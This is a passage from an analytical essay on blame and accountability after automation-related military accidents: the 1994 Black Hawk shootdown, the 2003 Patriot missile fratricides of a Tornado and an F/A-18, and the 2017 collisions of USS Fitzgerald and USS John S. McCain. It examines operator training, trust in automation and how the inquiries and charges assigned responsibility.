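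The inquiry into the pilots was much less thorough. Their own wing commander ran it, relying on the accident board's evidence and interviewing nobody. He charged May with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide but did not charge Wickson. At May's hearing the government called one witness, Wickson, who had immunity for his testimony. The hearing officer concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered him, and that this relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters independently. The Air Force dropped the charges.

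This reasoning may have been fair to May, but it left Wickson responsible for the decision to attack. His immunity covered only his testimony, so the Air Force could still have charged him on other evidence, but it never did. The wing commander had charged two of the operation's senior officers with dereliction, and the Air Force dismissed those charges without a hearing. Press accounts missed these charges, and Ruane, in *Officer Cleared In 'Friendly-Fire' Shootdown*, counted six officers charged instead of eight.

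Wang's court-martial lasted three weeks in June 1995. Prosecutors accused him of failing to warn the pilots, supervise two of his crew and maintain an accurate picture of the airspace. The main dispute was over the colour of the dots on the AWACS radar screens. A replay from one console seemed to show green dots at the helicopters' position, which would have marked them as friendly. Wang testified that he had seen only brown ones, and other radar operators supported him. His lawyer argued that he was a scapegoat for a failure of the whole control system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges* (1995).

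The jury of ten officers acquitted Wang after less than five hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Officer Acquitted in Downing of 2 Copters* (1995) reports that he told reporters, "The pilots made the decision to fire", and said that nothing from his crew had gone into that decision. But the charge against him was that his crew had told the pilots nothing useful.

In August 1995, six days after a House committee hearing on the case, General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, imposed further penalties. He had found that several officers' performance evaluations did not reflect their failures. Some had received promotions, awards or choice assignments since their reprimands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Chief Defends Way Iraq Incident Handled* (1995).

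| Officer | Outcome before August 1995 | Fogleman's penalty, besides a critical letter on file |
|---|---|---|
| Wickson, lead pilot | Letter of reprimand | No flying duty for three years |
| May, wingman | Charges dropped, letter of reprimand | No flying duty for three years |
| Wang, AWACS senior director | Acquitted | No aircraft-control duty for at least three years |
| Halcli, AWACS controller | Letter of reprimand as a punishment without trial | No aircraft-control duty for at least three years |
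| Lieutenant Ricky Wilson, AWACS controller for the zone | Charge dismissed, letter of reprimand | No aircraft-control duty for at least three years |
| Pilkington, commander of the operation | Letter of admonition, loss of that command | None |
| Brigadier General Curtis Emery, air commander | Letter of admonition | None |

Fogleman insisted that the justice system had "worked as it was supposed to", because its job was to find crimes and there had been none. His senior lawyer denied that public anger had prompted the penalties, but David Brahms, a retired Marine general and military lawyer, thought it plainly had.

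Congress then asked GAO to examine the investigations. After more than 160 interviews, GAO found two faults in the board's work besides the mistake about Mode I. The board had not discussed the pilots' duty to report to the airborne command element, and it had repeated a former commander's claim that this officer had no authority to make decisions, although better-informed witnesses had contradicted it. The board also did not know about an incident a week before the shootdown, when F-15 pilots at first ignored an airborne command element's orders to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then told their unit that the command element's word was final.

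Two of these three errors made the pilots look better than they should have, and the third did the same for the officer who could have stopped them. GAO still accepted the board's account of the chain of events. It found no sign that senior commanders had improperly influenced the criminal cases, but could not rule this out because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had handled those cases.

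### Practical drift

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* seeks to explain the shootdown, for which nearly two years of investigation had produced no culprit. Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, had once been a victim of friendly fire. He analysed the shootdown at the level of individuals, groups and the whole organization, and concluded that no single failure explained it. He connected the levels through "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

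In rough outline, headquarters writes rules for everyone, and each unit adjusts the ones it finds awkward to suit its own work. Because the adjustments save effort and nothing goes wrong, they become normal practice. On most days the units hardly depend on one another, so nobody notices how much their practices differ. When they do depend on one another, each unit expects the others to follow rules those units gave up long ago.

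The handling of the helicopters shows this drift. A controller was supposed to hand each aircraft over to a colleague when it entered the zone. Black Hawks usually flew only a few miles in and soon left, so the AWACS crews had stopped handing them over, probably to save work. This did no harm until two Black Hawks set off for Irbil. Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken console that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues disagree, because crews did not hand helicopters over even when the controllers sat side by side. Their account makes the drift more important.

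Something similar happened with the flight schedules. The head of one F-16 squadron, whose pilots sometimes flew low, had made a special effort to get the Black Hawks' flight details. The F-15s did not fly low, and their leader had not sought the details. Pilkington flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopters in the squadron's daily orders and assumed that every squadron had the same information.

Drift is a good explanation for why Wickson and May did not know about the Black Hawks, but a less convincing one for why they fired so soon. The director of operations had restated the duty to consult the airborne command element days before, so it had not lapsed. Snook points to fighter pilots' training to react fast and to how rarely they get a chance at combat in peacetime. But the helicopters were doing nothing hostile, and one expert suggested that a Hind posed almost no threat to an F-15. May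 told GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

### The families' objection

Many of the victims' relatives thought blaming a failed system excused everyone. Kaye Mounsey, whose husband had been a warrant officer on one of the helicopters, said after Wang's acquittal that 26 people were dead and "not one person held accountable". She and other relatives wanted the pilots and the AWACS crew in prison. Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, objected when the Air Force made Wickson an instructor. William Perry, the defense secretary, replied that many officers had been held accountable and their careers had suffered.

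Some members of Congress sided with the families. Representative Robert Dornan, who had chaired the House hearing, said accountability sometimes meant "that mistakes are career-ending", and he welcomed the penalties Fogleman had imposed. A Senate subcommittee also opened an inquiry, but the Defense Department refused to honour its subpoenas for four officers, and the Senate never published the results.

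The relatives had a point about how blame gets diluted. One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes, and treating them as equally serious makes hardly anyone's share look worth punishing. Attacking after a four-second look, with no threat and plenty of time, caused the shootdown more directly than leaving helicopters off a schedule, which only made it possible. Someone can accept everything Snook wrote about drift and still think that Wickson should not have gone on to teach. Prison, however, would have required a crime, and nobody seriously disputed that the pilots believed they were shooting at Iraqis.

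### How far this was a failure of automation

Wickson identified the Black Hawks by eye and fired. No computer classified them as hostile or recommended an attack. He had even more control over his weapon than a human in the loop on a ship, who usually sees only a symbol. Under a strict definition of automation, this case hardly belongs in the same category as Vincennes.

But the visual check was not independent of the electronics, as it was meant to be. Before Wickson made it, several IFF queries had failed, and two reports to the AWACS had brought no mention of friendly aircraft. He told GAO that he assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. A blurred shape with something on its sides was enough to confirm what he already expected, much as the crew of Vincennes had heard a descent because they expected an attack.

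Wickson also misjudged the evidence from the transponder check. All five of Andrus's explanations for the Mode IV failure describe how a genuine reply could be lost. False friendly replies should be much rarer, because the code is encrypted. A friendly reply lasting one second was therefore better evidence than several seconds without one, yet Wickson dismissed it as an anomaly. It was a good reason to look again, though it did not prove that the helicopters were friendly.

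The AWACS crew relied more heavily on automation, and its design served them poorly. The software removed the H from the helicopters' track when their signals faded and deleted an unanswered warning after a minute. Wang is the closest thing to a moral crumple zone in this case. He was the only officer to stand trial, although he had fired nothing and his crew was new and undertrained. But he had ignored the arrow, and his aircraft received the helicopters' replies for five minutes while the helicopters could still be told apart from the fighters. Elish's account would lead one to expect the two pilots to be tried, since they were nearest to the weapons, but neither was.

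## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, computers in the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and Patriot units shot down two of them. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both men aboard. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet.

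A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at screens in a cabin on the back of a truck. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop. The Army bought Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but by 2003 used it mainly against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step themselves.

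### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning from a raid on Baghdad in the second of a pair of Tornados. At 2:48 a.m., Main had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the aircraft, and its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The screen showed the symbol heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

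The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war.

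A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode, would have prevented the shot. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could also have queried the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

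The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew with that picture might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft.

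The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the board. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was measured. The difference matters because the board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

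### Who controlled the causes

The board listed eight contributory factors. It did not say who controlled each one, but its findings usually make that fairly clear.

| Who controlled it | Contributory factor | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's developers and the US Army | Classification criteria | They fitted missiles from all over the world, and also a landing Tornado |
| Commanders above the battery | Rules of engagement | They let a crew fire in self-defence at a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed |
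| The Army's air defence branch | Firing doctrine and training | Both favoured speed and trust in the system |
| Commanders who deployed the battery | Autonomous operation | The battery went to work without its communications equipment |
| The battery and its headquarters | Patriot IFF procedures | Nobody loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| RAF engineers and the equipment's designers | The Tornado's IFF | It failed without warning the crew |
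| Coalition air planners | Routes and airspace control | The return route took no account of where the Patriots were |
| Those who wrote the aircrew's orders | Instructions | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading |

The soldiers in the control station contributed to at most one of these, the missing codes, and the board suspected that their poor link to headquarters had made the codes hard to get. They did decide whether to fire in the last minute. Holding fire would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real missile could then have killed them. The captains of Stark and Vincennes had faced the same trade-off. The Army had settled it for the soldiers in advance by teaching them to shoot early.

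Main and Williams had even less control. They followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but they would have had to know about the failure to use it. The board concluded that Williams had not switched the IFF off, "either accidentally or consciously".

### A Patriot under fire

The next incident came on Monday 24 March, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, the same type of weapon that the previous day's Patriot crew had mistakenly thought it was firing at. The missile hit the friendly battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

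The pilot's mistake resembled the crew's. He had an electronic warning and little time, and he took the radar for part of an enemy missile system. He also had reason to be nervous. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes a history of the air war that describes how pilots had to manoeuvre violently or call an AWACS for help to make Patriots break their lock. UPI (2003) reported that White had also named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home.

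### The false missile near Karbala

The Patriot units that killed White were shooting at a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted targets checked again before any further shot. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

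On 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their carrier past Karbala when radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley maintains that the director meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptors were a new type that carried their own radar and struck the target directly. They searched for a ballistic missile but hit White's jet.

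US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler version in its summary, which stated that the command post had ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that version, people mistook a jet for a missile and decided to shoot it down, whereas in Hawley's nobody decided to fire at that moment. Hawley's version is probably closer to the truth, because his team had read the classified inquiry reports and an earlier account supports it. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, also describes an order to bring the launchers up that set off an automatic launch. A full reconstruction may be impossible because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

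In both versions, the operators were very sure of themselves. One battery reported a missile, and then a second, nearer the front, reported one heading for its own position. Central Command concluded that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Whether they should have been confident depends on what caused the false track. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist and Patriot critic Theodore Postol suggested that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. If so, two batteries could produce the same error at once.

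Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the system mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a ballistic missile. It would have displayed about ten false missiles along with the nine real ones, so a single report would have been wrong slightly more often than right. Suppose also that a second battery always confirms a real missile. If its errors are independent of the first battery's, it confirms a false missile only once in 4,000 times, and the two reports together are almost conclusive. But if the same interference reaches both radars, and the second battery confirms nine false missiles out of ten, its agreement multiplies the odds that the missile is real by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The two reports together would still be wrong about half the time.

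The Army had some warning of false tracks. Riggs spent the weeks before the invasion with the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the unit that later killed White. He watched soldiers stare at the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, opened the door and yelled, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs also cites an internal Army report that found that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

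### What the inquiries found

Central Command and the RAF board published their findings on the Tornado on the same day in May 2004. They agreed about the Patriot crew but disagreed about the cause. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that the soldiers had followed their procedures and were not negligent. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, a fault on the British side. The RAF board acknowledged that fault but listed it alongside five factors to do with Patriot and two to do with planning and instructions. Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

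Andrew Walker, the coroner at the airmen's inquest in October 2006, went further. He called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the siting of an isolated battery so close to a busy flight path, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He recorded a narrative verdict, which sets out how someone died without choosing a category such as accident or unlawful killing. He also found that the Patriot crew had been inadequately trained, whereas the RAF board had called them "fully trained". Both findings can be true, because the soldiers had completed the Army's course but it did not prepare them for the job.

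The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot's defence against missiles "a substantial success" because none of the nine missiles that Patriots engaged caused damage or deaths. It also named three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel wanted operators to have more control.

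A Raytheon spokesman, however, told SpaceNews that the panel's work confirmed the system had performed as designed. Fogarty had written much the same about Aegis. The statement is quite plausible for the Tornado, which is troubling because the design included criteria that a landing aircraft could meet.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began its work in 2004, after Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence training, complained about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The team calculated that two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, were fratricides, meaning attacks on their own side. Two losses in 41,000 sorties sounds like a rare accident, and that rate is the relevant one for a pilot wondering whether to fly. But a crew about to fire should keep in mind the rate per engagement, which is high enough to make the weapon sound defective.

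The military appears to have disciplined nobody for either shootdown. Central Command stated that nobody had faced charges or discipline over the Tornado. In White's case, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. But in December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said there were no plans to punish anyone and "no disciplinary action was warranted". Hawley, who thought the proposed reprimand unfair, does not say whether the director received it.

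### Hawley's argument about supervision

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, when his studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. Engineers had adapted its firing logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Lower down, where the sky is crowded and targets are harder to tell apart, the logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. At first the Army told units not to use automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble. After the 2003 losses, a member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

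He argues that automation gives operators less to do but requires them to know more. A soldier who works a weapon by hand can do much of the job by following a procedure, but one who supervises an automatic weapon has to catch its rare mistakes. To do that, he needs to understand how the software classifies tracks, know what else is in the air and stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens. Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

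After 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Training consisted largely of drills, and soldiers moved to other posts before they became proficient. Crews with this preparation can approve the computer's recommendation but have no good grounds for rejecting it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

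Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that everyone, including the developers, had assumed the crews would compensate, but no one had tested whether they could. He also criticized his own profession. In some 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, he found no mention of Three Mile Island or Vincennes.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He no longer knew what adequate training would be, and said that reliable supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". If he is right, giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board wanted, will not help much.

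Two episodes that Riggs heard about from his Army sources suggest that this is too gloomy. On the night White died, another battery about 100 miles further back saw its system reclassify his companion's F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers checked the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. It had lost contact with its command post and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. So crews could overrule the system when they had time to check it, or when they had just learned how badly it could go wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time and no such experience.

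In the first change after White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in the campaign. Hawley thinks this effectively removed them from the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission, though Iraq happened to have stopped firing ballistic missiles by then.

Later the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the decision to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. It also tried a larger battalion command post, because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. But when it tested new software in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the Army's evaluators found that the software required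 more of operators than the training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses had not become substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on too soon.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

### Who absorbed the blame

Main and Williams, the two airmen killed in the Tornado, were the first to be blamed for its loss. According to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), the allies initially blamed each other. Other Patriot soldiers heard that the airmen were at fault, and Riggs notes that news accounts claimed they had failed to turn on their IFF. For about a year, until the RAF board cleared them, the two men were fairly clear examples of moral crumple zones, because they had carried out the checks available to them and had no indication that the equipment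 had failed.

Attention then moved to the soldiers. A senior British defence source told The Times that "human intervention and technical failure" had caused the accident, and The Register (2004) described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology. Yet this criticism already covered the system and the training, and by 2005 a Fox News headline read *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The crew that fired on the Tornado does not fit Elish's description well, because official inquiries cleared the crew and traced most of the causes to other people.

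The crew was cleared, but nobody else was held responsible for the deaths. No public finding names a person responsible for the broad criteria, for sending a battery to work without its radios, or for failing to pass on the warning from Jordan. White's father, Dennis, who had flown in Vietnam, seems to have anticipated this. He told Riggs he worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems, and he complained that the Army had never told pilots its radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. When the findings came out, he said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

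Among the Patriot soldiers, the tactical director's blame is the hardest to judge. The director should have known which mode the batteries were in, so not knowing was a real mistake. But commanders had introduced the standby arrangement to allow a second look, and in automatic mode the order to get ready was also the order to fire. The Army board held that the director had enough evidence at the time to abort the missiles after launch, a judgement that Hawley calls an obvious case of hindsight bias.

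## The USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collisions of 2017

In January 2018, the US Navy charged five officers with negligent homicide after two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships, whereas nobody had faced charges over the Patriot shootdowns. USS Fitzgerald hit the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan on 17 June 2017, and seven sailors drowned. On 21 August, USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the oil tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Although neither ship fired a weapon, the collisions belong among these cases because equipment, staffing and training had failed well before the crashes, and the Navy still tried to hold individuals criminally responsible. On McCain, the sailors were using a computerized steering system whose screens did not clearly show which of them was steering.

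### How McCain's crew lost the steering

The Navy had bought the touch-screen system from Northrop Grumman partly to reduce crew numbers. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen people or more, and the new controls would let as few as three navigate the ship. In a 2019 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues found that McCain's system had issued 63 alerts in August alone. Most concerned steering, and most were fixed quickly, usually by rebooting. Higher-ups had waived the requirement to carry a technician specially trained on the system.

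The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the automated functions in crowded waters, and that morning he ordered the system into backup manual mode. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe," he told investigators. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moves from one station to another only after sailors at both have pressed a button. In backup mode, any station can take over steering on its own, so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez did not realise that he had removed a safeguard, and the manual on board was three years out of date.

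Shortly before 5:21 a.m., Sanchez noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to manage steering and speed together. Bordeaux had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship alone only six times. Sanchez told him to keep the wheel while another sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, took over the speed at a neighbouring station, the lee helm. During the handover, the steering also went to Mitchell's station. The three sailors involved denied touching anything that could have moved it. A small box of green text on each screen showed which station had control, but neither man noticed. Bordeaux turned the wheel, nothing happened, and at 5:20:39 he called out that he had lost steering. The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course, and without it the ship began to drift left.

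Mismatched throttles then made the turn much sharper. McCain had two propeller shafts, and when the throttles were "ganged", or linked, moving one moved both. But a sailor had to transfer control of the shafts to another station one at a time. Anthony Gillilan, who supervised the two helmsmen, had transferred only the left shaft when Bordeaux's call interrupted him. The right one followed later, and by then the throttles were no longer linked. Mitchell remembered checking the box that linked them, but the investigators found that they had stayed unlinked. When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, Mitchell slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept turning at the rate for about 20 knots, and over the next 79 seconds the ship swung left by more than 45 degrees. Sanchez stared at an indicator that showed the rudders pointing straight ahead.

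The crew had one more way to recover. The helm and the backup station in the stern each had a big red button that gave control to the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew thought the button on the bridge sent control to the stern. When sailors in the stern pressed their button and got the steering, someone on the bridge tried to help by pressing the other one, which moved control back to the bridge. The stern station regained control at 5:23:27, and the ship and the tanker collided 31 seconds later.

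### No malfunction, and still a bad design

The NTSB, which looks for causes and does not assign legal fault, concluded that the steering had worked throughout. Fogarty had made a similar finding about Aegis, and Raytheon's spokesman a similar claim about Patriot. But the NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", according to the findings reproduced in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that sailors could do it. Mitchell in particular was acutely tired. If somebody had pressed the red button at the helm as soon as Bordeaux called out, the ship would probably have missed the tanker.

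Gillilan and Mitchell had even less preparation than the rest of the watch because they had come from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had no such system. Singapore's inquiry found that nobody had compensated for the differences between the ships' controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* notes that the manual did not mention the button that ganged the throttles, so studying it would have been of limited help.

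In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship. The crew's confusion and failure to follow emergency procedures were contributing causes. In the Uber crash, the board named the operator's failure as the probable cause and the company's poor oversight as a contributing one. The difference is reasonable, because Vasquez was not looking at the road, whereas McCain's sailors were watching their controls closely and could not work out what was wrong.

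The crew did make mistakes that better screens would not have prevented. Sanchez's navigator and second-in-command both advised him to put extra sailors on watch for the approach, but he refused so the crew could get another hour of sleep. He rearranged the controls when other ships were already close. Nobody checked what Mitchell was doing with the throttles, and nobody radioed nearby ships about the steering, although Sanchez's standing orders required it.

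### The return to physical throttles

In 2019 the Navy planned to spend the next seven years putting physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and refitting 32 existing ones. With two levers side by side, a sailor can feel when one is ahead of the other, and an officer standing behind can see it. McCain's screen showed this only through a small box and two sliders.

The change does not by itself prove that the old design was at fault, since a navy may improve equipment that was already good enough. But in its own review of the collisions, the Navy had found "known vulnerabilities" in how the system shifted steering and thrust, and had criticized designers for tending to add automation to save money without considering its operators. The Navy's spokesman nevertheless told Miller and colleagues that the system had played no major role, and cited human error made worse by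 complacency and indifference. That is hard to believe, given that the Navy was about to replace the controls on dozens of ships.

The Navy's new instructions also required captains using the system to split steering and speed control between two sailors, as Sanchez had. The NTSB wanted crews to stay in computer-assisted mode except in an emergency. Together, these changes suggest that Sanchez was right to divide the work but did so at a bad moment and in the wrong mode.

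### Fitzgerald's radar and its watch

Fitzgerald did not have the new system, and its crew made more basic mistakes. The container ship ACX Crystal was approaching from the right, so the rules for ships at sea required Fitzgerald to give way. The night was clear enough to see the other ship from up to 12 miles away. Lieutenant (junior grade) Sarah Coppock, the officer in charge of the bridge, believed the ships would pass at least 1,500 yards apart, according to The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017). The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, had left orders to wake him in case of doubt. He was asleep a 30-second walk away, and nobody called him. At the last moment Coppock panicked and turned the destroyer into ACX Crystal's path.

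The combat information centre should have given Coppock a second view of the traffic. Navy Times (2019) obtained the Navy's internal investigation, by Rear Admiral Brian Fort, which the Navy had kept from the public. Fort found "zero communication" between her team and the centre's before the danger became obvious. Coppock avoided talking to the centre out of personal distrust, according to Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019).

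The centre's crew could not have told her much anyway. Their remote control for one of the main radars was broken, with masking tape over a dead button, and replacement buttons had been on order for 194 days. The radar was set to long pulse, which suits distant ships, rather than short pulse, which shows nearby ships more clearly. Defense News reports that it had probably been that way all year. The radar could track 50 ships automatically, but the crew believed the feature caused problems and left it off. One petty officer therefore pressed a button about 1,000 times an hour to follow four or five ships by hand. Fort testified that this was "a lot of activity" but not really what he would call "vigilant activity".

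The crews of both ships had stopped using automation they no longer trusted, and in both cases the manual alternative was worse. The Patriot crews had shown the opposite tendency. Calling this under-trust is a little unfair to the sailors, because their distrust was sensible. Technicians had been unable to reproduce either the faults in Fitzgerald's automatic tracking or the crashes of McCain's navigation system, so the crews had equipment that malfunctioned for no known reason. But nobody had taught them what they would lose by doing without it.

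The fleet's schedule made matters worse. Technicians were due to look at Fitzgerald's electronic charts in April 2017, but the visit was canceled because the ship had to go to sea. Fitzgerald had passed only seven of the 22 certification tests the Navy required of destroyers, and had come dangerously close to other vessels at least three times in the preceding weeks, according to USNI Blog's *We were warned … yet here it is for all to see*. Some of the crew reportedly worked 100-hour weeks. Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, commander of the 7th Fleet, which included both ships, had repeatedly asked his superiors for more sailors and more time to train them.

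This time the NTSB found that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take early action to avoid the other ship (*Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal*). It listed the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue among the contributing causes. Even with bad radar, Coppock could still have looked out of the window or woken her captain.

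### The charges and how they collapsed

At first the Navy treated both collisions as matters for internal discipline. In August 2017 Aucoin fired Benson and his second-in-command and punished others, but recommended no trials. His superior, Admiral Scott Swift, told him that the Navy's leaders would have rejected a trial anyway, according to ProPublica. Three days after Aucoin's hearings, McCain collided with the tanker. The admiral who handled that case did not recommend trials either.

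Congress then summoned Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy. Senator John McCain, whose father and grandfather the second ship was named after, told the victims' families that he would hold people accountable. Richardson assigned Admiral Frank Caldwell to review the punishments. Caldwell ran the Navy's nuclear operations and had no known experience of courts-martial. On 16 January 2018 he charged both ships' captains and three junior officers from Fitzgerald with offences including negligent homicide, and a chief petty officer from McCain with dereliction of duty. The *US Navy Statement on USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2018) announced the charges. ProPublica found that the Navy had charged nobody with negligent homicide in 12 fatal accidents at sea since 1969.

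| Accused | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | Fitzgerald's captain | Homicide charge dropped in June 2018, the rest in April 2019; letter of censure |
| Lieutenant Natalie Combs | In charge of Fitzgerald's combat information centre | The same as Benson |
| Lieutenant Irian Woodley | Tracked ships on Fitzgerald's sensors | All charges dropped in June 2018; a board let him stay in the Navy |
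| Coppock | In charge of Fitzgerald's bridge | Pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty; reprimand and loss of pay |
| Sanchez | McCain's captain | Pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty; reprimand and loss of $6,000 in pay |
| Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler | Trained McCain's helmsmen | Pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty; demotion, costing about $200,000 in retirement pay |

The homicide charges looked weak early on. The officer who conducted the preliminary hearing for Combs and Woodley advised against trying either of them. He reasoned that poor performance was not in itself a crime and that Coppock, who bore more responsibility, had received a light punishment, according to USNI News' *Navy Drops Homicide Charges* (2018). Caldwell sent Combs to trial anyway, on lesser charges.

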